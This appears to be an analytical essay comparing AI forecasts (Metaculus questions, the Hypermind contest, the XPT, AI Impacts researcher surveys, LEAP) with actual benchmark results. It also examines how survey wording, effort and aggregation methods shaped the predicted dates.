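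Quotations showing that AI researchers were too optimistic are as easy to collect as quotations showing that they were too pessimistic. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists would be a leading example of excessive optimism, which used to be the standard complaint. A 2016 review by Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, lists among common objections to AI forecasts that AI researchers have always been very optimistic and have continually been proved wrong. Ten years later, the popular story is that they were too pessimistic. The memorable quotations changed along with the technology, and the people who collect either kind don't report how many forecasts they passed over.

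Katja Grace, who compiled that list of objections and did not find them compelling, tried to gather every known published prediction of human-level AI and every known survey. A complete set removes the journalist's choice of which predictions to include, but forecasters still choose whether to publish, and those who publish a date for human-level AI probably hold stronger views than those who don't. Brundage similarly complained that most people make few public predictions that anyone could prove false.

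A single dated forecast can still refute the claim that nobody expected something, as Legg's does for human-level AI in the 2020s. When forecasters write down their reasons as well as numbers, readers can also see which reasons failed. Brundage's review is more useful for this than a collection of quotations because it connects particular misses to particular habits. But estimating how often forecasters erred, and in which direction, requires a full list of questions fixed in advance.

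### What Metaculus asked

Metaculus' *When will AI arrive?* (2017) announced a series called AI Milestones, with 16 questions at launch. The questions covered self-driving taxis and trucks, robots for assembly work, speech transcription, simple programming, poker, StarCraft 2, football and Angry Birds. Users could also forecast when a machine would outscore three capable people on a very general exam, and when AI would write programs as capable as the people who build AI. Metaculus planned to track how the forecasts changed and to give more weight to users with good records.

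A few questions from those years show how hard the results are to interpret. In December 2015, before the series began, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human* (Adrian, 2015) asked about the board game Go. The crowd put the probability at 90%, and an AI won in March. But the question stayed open until March 1, and in January DeepMind had announced that its program had already beaten the European champion. Metaculus displays the crowd's forecast as it stood when the question closed, by which time the answer may be nearly obvious.

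*When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (SynthBioWpnsKill1GHum2050, 2019) allowed dates up to November 2023. The crowd correctly expected a win to take longer. However, the displayed forecast has the same weakness of dating from the end of the question's run, and DeepMind may have stopped trying. Scientific American reported that the company considered its StarCraft project complete, although AlphaStar's final version could not beat the world's best player.

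Metaculus forecasters clearly underestimated the pace of progress in machine translation. *When will machine translation achieve a "word accuracy score"* (2017) asked when a system would score 45 for English-to-French translation on BLEU, which measures how closely a machine's wording matches human translations. The record was then 40.56. When the question closed in August 2018, the median forecast was January 2021, and forecasters gave a 75% chance that the milestone would come after August 2019. Metaculus gives the actual date as October 2, 2018.

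The question's full title refers to matching professional translators, which makes the crowd's error sound more impressive than it was. The question's author took a BLEU score of 50 as the professional level and set the threshold about halfway between the existing record and 50. Five years later, Levermore and Alexander both judged that AI still did not translate as well as a bilingual amateur. The crowd underestimated how fast the BLEU score would rise, but that score was a poor measure of translation skill.

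Forecasts on other questions could not be scored. *What will be the best score in the 2019/2020 Winograd Schema* (Anthony, 2018) asked about a contest in working out what pronouns refer to. The crowd forecast 88.7%, but Metaculus ruled the outcome ambiguous. The general exam question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), is open until 2040. It had attracted about 2,800 forecasters by November 2025, when the crowd put the chance at 96%, but by then language models had changed opinion. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the expected date on another Metaculus question, about the arrival of general AI, had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in about a year.

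### How the crowd scored

Metaculus has enough AI questions to score as a group, which helps because results from single questions can be misleading. Many of these questions date from after 2020, so the results cover the platform's record up to early 2023, not just its first years.

The forecaster Vasco Grilo, whose analysis Alexander summarizes, compared the site with a rule that requires no knowledge of AI. For each question, the rule looks at similar questions that already have answers and forecasts

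(1 + number answered yes) / (2 + number answered).

If three out of ten similar questions resolved yes, the rule gives a forecast of 4/12, or 33%. Grilo applied it to 56 AI questions and to 1,372 questions on all subjects. The crowd's scores come from larger sets (64 and 1,735), so the comparison is approximate.

| Brier score | AI questions | All questions | AI Milestones series |
|---|---|---|---|
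| Base-rate rule | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.200 |
| Median forecaster | 0.210 | 0.127 | 0.219 |
| Forecasters weighted by track record | 0.160 | 0.122 | 0.091 |

Metaculus's weighted forecast beat the rule by 0.088 on AI and by 0.125 on all subjects. (Alexander's article misplaces the decimal points.) The gap between AI and all subjects was much larger for the median forecaster, who beat the rule by 0.038 on AI and by 0.120 overall. On the AI Milestones series the median forecaster did slightly worse than the rule, though only seven of those questions had answers. Weighting improved forecasts far more on AI than elsewhere, which suggests that a minority of users were good at forecasting AI. AI may be unusually hard to predict, or, as Alexander suggests, Metaculus may ask harder questions about it or have users who know less about AI than about other subjects. According to Open Philanthropy, a larger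 analysis by Metaculus, covering 152 AI questions, also found that the forecasts were better than chance but worse than the site's average.

An earlier review of the site's AI questions tested whether the crowd expected developments too early or too late, which Brier scores don't show. It used forecasts from a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answers became obvious. Forty-one questions asked whether some development would happen by a deadline. The crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, the chance of a result that low would be about 2.5%. But the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, so the evidence that the crowd was too optimistic is weaker than that figure suggests.

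Another 41 questions asked when an event would happen. Seven of the events had happened, six of them earlier than predicted, but this is weak evidence that the crowd was too cautious, because most of the other events were not due yet. Of the five events that the crowd had thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, only two had. The forecasters were also overconfident about quantities. On 16 questions with numerical answers, half the results should have fallen inside the crowd's middle 50% range, but only two did. Progress was faster than the range implied on eight of the questions and slower on six.

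The deadline questions, a few of which were unrelated to the speed of AI, ran for less than a year, and half ran for 77 days or less. In so short a time, a development can fail to appear because a laboratory postponed a paper or nobody entered a contest. Brundage's one-year forecasts erred in the same direction, and he cited Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The translation forecast, which looked several years ahead, predicted slower progress than occurred. One question can't establish the law, but the same crowd may overestimate progress over three months and underestimate it over five years.

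## Forecasts of language model performance from 2021 to 2026

The researchers who answered the 2016 and 2019 surveys gained nothing by being accurate, so their errors on language might have come from answering quickly. If so, people who tried harder should have avoided them. Since 2021, several groups have run a better test by asking for numerical forecasts of scores on named benchmarks, sometimes offering prizes, and grading the answers within a few years. Most of the forecasts again underestimated progress on language, but a few were close.

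### The Hypermind contest

Steinhardt's research group had created the MATH benchmark, and in August 2021 he commissioned forecasts of the record score on MATH and three other benchmarks. Forecasters recruited through Hypermind gave a probability distribution for each record on June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years.

MATH and MMLU test language models. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognize actions in short videos. Adversarial CIFAR-10 tests robustness, meaning whether a system can still identify a picture that someone has slightly altered to fool it.

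| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

Both language results were scores the crowd had considered very unlikely. The video and robustness results differed from the crowd's central forecasts, but it had given such scores a reasonable chance. As in the 2016 survey, the largest errors were on language and mathematics.

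The error on MATH was so large partly because of timing. The record was 6.9% in August 2021 and didn't change until Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had waited one more day, the record would have been about 7% and the crowd would have looked slightly too optimistic. But the crowd forecast only a little over 50% for June 2025, and AI would still have reached that level about three years early.

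Steinhardt considered whether these forecasters were bad at forecasting. Hypermind's software limited how widely they could spread their probabilities on some questions. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a wider spread might have rescued his MMLU forecast but very probably not his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety used software without this limit and gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50% in 2026, a level it passed in 2022.

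The contest is only indirect evidence about machine-learning researchers, because Hypermind recruited professional forecasters. Steinhardt's impression was that the typical researcher would have done worse. In 2021 he had written that the crowd's MATH forecast for 2025 seemed surprisingly high, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than most researchers. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

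### Better forecasts in the second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for the top MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023, with his reasons. The MATH record reached 69.6%. He had given about a 59% chance of a higher score, so he was slightly too optimistic. He was slightly too cautious about MMLU, giving about a 34% chance of a score above the 86.4% that was reached. Metaculus forecasters gave similar distributions on the same date and did about as well.

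For MATH, Steinhardt had estimated how much each of several possible improvements could add to scores, including larger models, more training on mathematics, and better methods of getting a model to reason step by step. He expected only some of these to happen within the year, but most did. He also forgot that larger models would be trained on more text. For MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from scaling up general-purpose models. Two good forecasts are a small sample, but the reasoning behind them was also mostly sound.

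Reported MATH scores from 2023 differ because not all of them followed the contest's rules. The 69.6% score came from a version of GPT-4 that did. Another method from the same research scored about ten points higher, but its training used data that the contest did not allow. A paper published after the deadline reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Running code broke the contest's ban on calculators, which existed because some competition problems are easy to solve with a program that tries every possible answer.

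Hypermind's forecasters, who had also seen the first year's results, predicted MATH scores well in the second year but again predicted far too low a score on MMLU. In July 2022, their median MMLU forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%, so people without inside knowledge could see that the forecast was low.

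Inside knowledge would have helped close the rest of the gap. One forecaster in the contest skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did. Outsiders were predicting both what was technically possible and when laboratories would publish results, some of which already existed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They answered questions about the near and distant future, tried to persuade each other where they disagreed, and could then revise their answers. The organizers wanted to know whether debate changes minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years accurately have distinctive views on the risk of human extinction.

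By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 were about how AI systems performed on tests, including QuALITY, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about long passages of text. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
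|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Each percentage is best read as the chance the forecasters gave to a result at least that good, or that early. A well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50% over many questions, so even a good forecaster will have some low ones. If the four questions were independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would average as low as the experts about one time in 25, and as low as the superforecasters about one time in a thousand.

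But the same advances in language models raised all four results, so the experts' record is only modest evidence of a bias toward predicting slow progress. The superforecasters' record is harder to attribute to bad luck.

The superforecasters' first forecasts on MATH suggest that some were not following the field. The first stage ended around July 2022, shortly after Minerva scored 50.3%, yet the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would be above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts considerably in the second stage, which ended around October. By then, at least one participant had cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as a warning against underestimating progress. The AI experts' median forecast for 2024 was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance of a score above 95%.

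Forecasters in the same tournament underestimated progress in language models but overestimated progress in green technology, so general caution about technology does not explain their errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. A handful of questions in each field is too few to show how general this contrast is.

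Some of the tournament's boldest AI questions remain open until 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts gave 9%.

### The researcher surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated the 2016 survey in 2022, with 738 respondents. Alexander, who had been impressed by the 2016 milestone forecasts, found the new ones much worse. By his count in 2023, nine milestones had come early, and eight of these fell outside the researchers' 90% range. Some had already been met when the researchers answered, such as writing simple Python code, which Alexander dates to 2021.

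The eight extreme cases are more informative than the nine early arrivals, which are unremarkable so soon after a survey. If the researchers had been well calibrated and had given each of the 32 milestones about a 10% chance of arriving by a certain year, about three should eventually have arrived by then. Eight had done so within about a year of the survey, although one model may account for several of them.

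The 2022 respondents did worse on this measure than the 2016 group, despite having six more years of evidence, including GPT-3. Those who gave future dates for things AI could already do misjudged its existing abilities. Researchers who publish in one part of machine learning may know little about the latest results in another, so they may not be up to date on language models.

*2022 AI expert survey results* gave a preliminary date of 2059 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, close to the 2061 forecast in the 2016 survey. Later publications, such as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), give 2060 for the 2022 survey. The one-year difference probably comes from recalculation after the preliminary report.

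The forecast date moved much further between 2022 and 2023. In October 2023, AI Impacts received responses from 2,778 researchers, 15% of those it contacted, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The questions were nearly identical to those of 2022, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the year for a 50% chance of HLMI was now 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 forecast. Respondents also put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 10%.

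The forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 in little more than a year, which suggests that events between the two surveys, including the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, went well beyond what researchers had expected. HLMI has not arrived, so it is too early to know whether either date is right. The two surveys also had different respondents, but the sample is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain the shift.

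The 2023 respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching each of several practical milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that listeners couldn't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, and downloading a language model and training it further without help. Models that can finish a week of software work can very probably do the first and last of these. If so, the researchers' forecasts were too late by perhaps a year or two, a much smaller error than many of those in 2022.

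### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. LEAP regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compares its forecasts and his own with what happened.

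| Measure | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026; most participants lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026, well above average for all three groups | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon | Group medians of 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours reached by spring 2026 |
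| Solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem | Experts: 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Solved in September 2026 |

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* explains that a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing an answer correctly without doing the mathematics. Todd's longer-term forecast was 97% in 2030, and AI came within three points of that more than three years early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which consists of problems from programming competitions, AI scored more than twice what Todd had predicted by the end of 2025, a year before the forecast date.

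Forecasters made these predictions after the failures of 2021 and 2022 had become well known, so ignorance of those failures probably doesn't explain the new errors. Todd gives two reasons for his own. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the faster one continued. He also underestimated gains at low scores. On the kind of curve that benchmark results had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%.

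The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon came later and covered a shorter period. They used the 80% horizon, which is shorter than the 50% horizon because it demands greater reliability. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours.

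Todd writes that AI reached three hours in April, which seems to conflict with a record of 1.5 hours on April 20. This is probably because METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on May 8, while Todd dates the achievement by the model's release. On either date, AI had reached the public's year-end forecast, and come close to the experts' and superforecasters', with more than seven months left.

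An increase in the 80% horizon from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December would mean a doubling about every seven months. If it instead doubled every 3.6 months from April, like the 50% horizon, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of 2026, but the two horizons may not grow at the same speed. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of roughly five to nine, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

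The median expert predicted that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 2028 and the public 2037. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts, whereas in the XPT four years earlier they had expected slower progress. The XPT result therefore doesn't show that superforecasters will always expect slower AI progress than experts.

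### Famous open problems in mathematics

The forecast that missed by the most years in this period concerned mathematics. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey, described in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did not expect AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey, about 28 years before the median date.

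These researchers may still have given success by 2026 a small chance, but they were discussing a famous list of problems rather than a vague idea of human-level intelligence. Unlike the respondents of 2016, they had also already seen language models reach most of the older text milestones.

The LEAP question is easier to satisfy, because it also counts AI that "substantially" helps people to solve a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. A straight line between the two reaches 50% in about 2037 or 2038, some 16 years earlier than the date from the 2024 survey. The easier wording accounts for some of the difference, and the experts on the panel may also follow AI more closely than the average conference-paper author.

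LEAP's median expert gave a 10% chance of success by 2027, but the experts disagreed widely. A quarter gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 81%. A substantial minority was therefore much less surprised than the median expert. Superforecasters and the public gave answers similar to the experts', so expertise made little difference on this question.

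Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, even lower than the median expert's, though he was more optimistic than most about benchmarks. He expected FrontierMath scores to rise more slowly, and thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would succeed on open problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

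The Olympiad forecasts make bad luck a less likely explanation for the errors. Three differently chosen groups made forecasts, in the XPT in 2022, the survey in 2024 and LEAP in 2025, and all three expected mathematics to take longer than it did. The Olympiad and Navier–Stokes results are related, since a model that can solve Olympiad problems is better placed to attempt research, but they came 14 months apart and required different abilities. An Olympiad contestant knows that a short solution exists, whereas nobody could be sure that any known method could solve the Navier–Stokes problem.

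### Forecasters who came close

Forecasts from the same period in Metaculus's AI Progress Tournament, however, were not consistently too fast or too slow when taken together. This is evidence against the idea that anyone who forecasts AI will underestimate it. But errors may have offset each other, as in the 2016 survey, so the tournament is weaker evidence about language models in particular.

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, provides a closer comparison because it covered specific benchmarks. Between November 30, 2024, and January 20, 2025, 421 respondents predicted AI's results at the end of 2025, including scores on five benchmarks related to AI research and development (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). One was RE-Bench, which consists of open-ended machine-learning problems.

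Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the median forecast as "on the money (for the most part)" on these benchmarks. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* likewise calls the combined forecast about right. On other questions, respondents erred in both directions, underestimating AI companies' revenue and overestimating public attention to AI.

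FrontierMath was a partial exception. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported a score of 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, it would have clearly underestimated progress, because o3 would have passed its median forecast within weeks.

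The respondents were also unusual. Epoch AI, which admits it is simplifying, describes them as junior AI professionals who thought HLMI might have terrible consequences and expected it by 2040, earlier than the 2023 researcher survey's forecast of 2047. Many people concerned with AI safety hold such views, but the typical machine-learning researcher does not. AI Digest's results therefore show that people who expected fast progress could predict the next year's benchmark scores fairly well, but are poor evidence that researchers in general could have done so.

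A one-year forecast is also easier than a longer one. AI Digest's respondents could see the latest score on each benchmark and had to extend the trend by only about 12 months. FrontierMath scores then rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, which respondents who forecast 2025 accurately would not necessarily have predicted.

People who expect rapid progress can also overestimate it. Dean and Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves extremely quickly. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he considers, though still too fast. *AI 2027* presents the course of events its authors thought most likely, not a median, so a somewhat slower outcome is less of an error than it would be for a survey.

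## How survey wording and effort shaped the answers

A researcher who predicts in a survey that AI will write hit songs in ten years may be reporting a settled belief or may have made up the number on the spot. If most of the answers were improvised, the wrong dates are poor evidence of what researchers believed about language models. AI Impacts asked randomly chosen groups the same questions in different words. If the beliefs were settled, the groups should have given similar answers, but many of the answers varied with the wording.

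### Asking for a date or a probability

In the 2016 survey, half of the sample gave dates and the other half gave probabilities, and the probability group's answers implied slower progress. For a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, the first group's median date for an even chance was ten years away, so the second group's probabilities for ten years should have centered on 50%. Their median was 27.5%, according to AI Impacts. For HLMI, the first group gave an even chance within 40 years, and the second gave a 30% chance within the same period. The gap was especially wide for AI beating the best Go players after playing only as many practice games as those players have. The first group gave an even chance within eight and a half years, and the second a 10% chance within ten.

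So few people answered each milestone question that any single gap could be chance. Fifteen of the 32 milestones are easy to compare because people asked for dates gave a median of exactly ten years. For those milestones, the ten-year probability from people asked for probabilities was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five, and above 50% for three: transcribing speech, assembling Lego sets and imitating a Taylor Swift song. The effect on HLMI is better established, because many more people answered and the effect reappeared in later surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in 2023, the even-chance date was 17 years away for people asked for dates and 34 years away for people asked for probabilities.

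Grace and colleagues found no clear evidence in the forecasting literature on which wording produces more accurate predictions, so they averaged the answers to both. For language, asking for dates now looks more accurate. Linear interpolation between the stated probabilities implies that the group that gave dates expected AI to reach 5.8 of the eleven text milestones within ten years, while the group that gave probabilities expected 3.9. AI has reached at least six. Much of the researchers' apparent pessimism about language at the ten-year mark therefore depends on which group is scored. But the group that gave dates had expected only about 3.4 of these milestones by the end of 2022, when AI had reached five, and neither group was close on mathematics.

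### Tasks or occupations

In the 2016 survey, some respondents forecast HLMI, which covers every task, while others forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2061 and of full automation in 2138. For the next 20 years, the median answer was a 10% chance of HLMI and a 0.01% chance of full automation.

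The gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor persisted across both surveys. *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor* lists 2060 for the former and 2164 for the latter in the 2022 survey, and 2047 and 2116 in the 2023 survey.

The order of the questions may explain part of the gap between the HLMI and full-automation forecasts. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did so for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to go. In 2016, the median estimates for an even chance of automation were 50 years for AI researchers and 100 years for the last occupation. Someone who had just given those answers could hardly give 40 years for all occupations. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that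 science would continue without major disruption. *Thousands of AI Authors* does not settle what caused the gap.

In the 2023 survey, researchers also estimated how far their own field had come toward human-level performance since they joined it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct HLMI question and 93 for occupations.

### Answers that stay the same distance away

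People who have never thought about a date may, whenever they are asked, name a span that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years. Alexander connects this habit with Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. A forecast of 30 years is near enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

Repeating a survey can expose respondents' habit of naming the same number of years whenever they are asked. Over six years, that habit would move their predicted dates six years later, while respondents with a particular year in mind should still name it unless they have learned something new. Alexander compared the median dates from 2016 and 2022 for all 32 milestones and found a median shift of three years, halfway between no change and the full six. The mean shift was only about one year, because the dates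 for theorems, the Putnam competition and a best-selling novel moved 14 to 29 years earlier.

Few milestones moved by three years. In 2016, the median forecast was exactly ten years away for 15 milestones and exactly five years away for four. In 2022, it was ten years away for six and five years away for 16. For eight milestones, the median fell from ten years to five, which moved the predicted date only from 2026 to 2027. For ten others, the median wait changed by no more than a year. Respondents had shortened many of their forecasts after six years of progress, but often by replacing one round number with another.

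People who always give the same number of years as their forecast can look accurate in one survey and inaccurate in a later one. If they answer *k* years in year *t*, and the event happens in year *T*, their error is *t* + *k* − *T*, which increases by one with each year that passes. By Alexander's grading, AI learned to sort very long lists of numbers in 2022. Respondents in 2016 had said five years, or 2021, which was one year too early. Respondents in 2022 also said five years, which by then meant 2027, five years too late.

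A good score in 2016 is therefore evidence of foresight only if respondents could tell which tasks were nearer. Levermore's shuffling test suggests that the 2016 respondents could, to some extent. Those in 2022 barely could, since Alexander puts the correlation between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. About three months after that survey closed, ChatGPT reached five milestones that respondents had put four, five, five, nine and ten years away.

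Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) don't fit the pattern as well. The predicted date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 37. By 2023 it was 24 years.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for such clustering in much older predictions in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). In their collection of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, both experts and non-experts most often put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that had already failed looked much like the ones still open. Armstrong and Sotala also tested whether forecasters predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to benefit from it, and found no evidence for this. Their collection leaves out people who chose not to publish a date.

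### Time spent and who replied

The surveys left little time for thought. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 survey to 12 minutes to encourage replies. AI Impacts estimated that its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) would take 15 minutes and told respondents to "just give us your current best guesses". In 2023, it paid respondents $50 for a survey it estimated would take a median of 16 minutes. They answered an average of six or seven questions about dates, each requiring three numbers. Even if they had spent no time on the rest of the survey, 16 minutes would have allowed about 50 seconds per number. Of the 2,752 people who answered these questions, 206 gave at least one set of answers in which an event was less likely to have happened by a later year than by an earlier one, which is impossible. The analysis excluded those answers.

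Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Katja Grace on why expert opinion isn't a great guide*, report that Grace, who led the surveys, considered the predicted dates only weak evidence. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methodology, which Grace published in October 2025, calls experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable". However, Grace defends the sample.

Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, which critics complained about, but Grace replies that this is normal for a survey of its size. One review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The survey showed most questions to only a random fraction of respondents, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, contrary to the complaint that respondents had skipped many questions. Some critics also suspected that people worried about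 AI were more likely to reply, but the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive.

Some groups did reply less often. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. The shortage of industry researchers might matter for language models, since companies built the leading ones and their staff saw the results first. But *Introducing LEAP* found no clear differences between the forecasts of industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy experts, so more replies from industry might not have changed the median much. People who had studied in Asia were also slightly underrepresented, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than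 the others. Their underrepresentation would make the surveys' dates slightly too late, but not by nearly enough to explain errors of decades.

### How the analysis changes the headline date

Analysts calculated the "2047" that news reports quote from the 2023 survey by combining respondents' forecasts. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The analysts fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, then averaged the curves' probabilities for every year. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) redid the calculation with other methods.

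The original analysis fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points, and it distorted some people's answers badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Most of the curves fitted well enough, though, and replacing them with curves that matched every point barely changed the combined forecast.

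The method of combining respondents' answers mattered more. If three researchers give HLMI a 2%, 10% and 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. The mean gives higher probabilities than the median for early years because a minority of respondents expected HLMI very soon. It gives lower probabilities for distant years because another minority still doubted that HLMI would have arrived by then. Adamczewski used the median, with very little confidence that it was the better choice, and also merged the answers about tasks and occupations.

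| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks only, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations only, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey therefore supports an even-chance date of 2047, 2073 or 2110. Most readers see only the earliest. Of 20 articles citing the survey that Adamczewski checked, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends the new analysis.

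Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, as long as the wording and method stay the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's panelists include well-known specialists, but a confusing question also spoiled one of the panel's most prominent results. The Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The institute reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

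Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't give the candidate a 55% chance of winning. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far the two can diverge. To adapt one of titotal's examples, suppose a panelist believes rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, 90% of the panel will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected vote share is

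0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%.

Because the institute scores this question by squared error, 36% is the panelist's best answer. Under the same assumptions, someone who answered 23% would believe rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. But at least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so nobody can work out what the panel believed.

By early December 2025, the institute had corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI progressed, whereas a vote gives a result that can be scored. One of them, Ezra Karger, said the criticism had no large effect on the results because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings.

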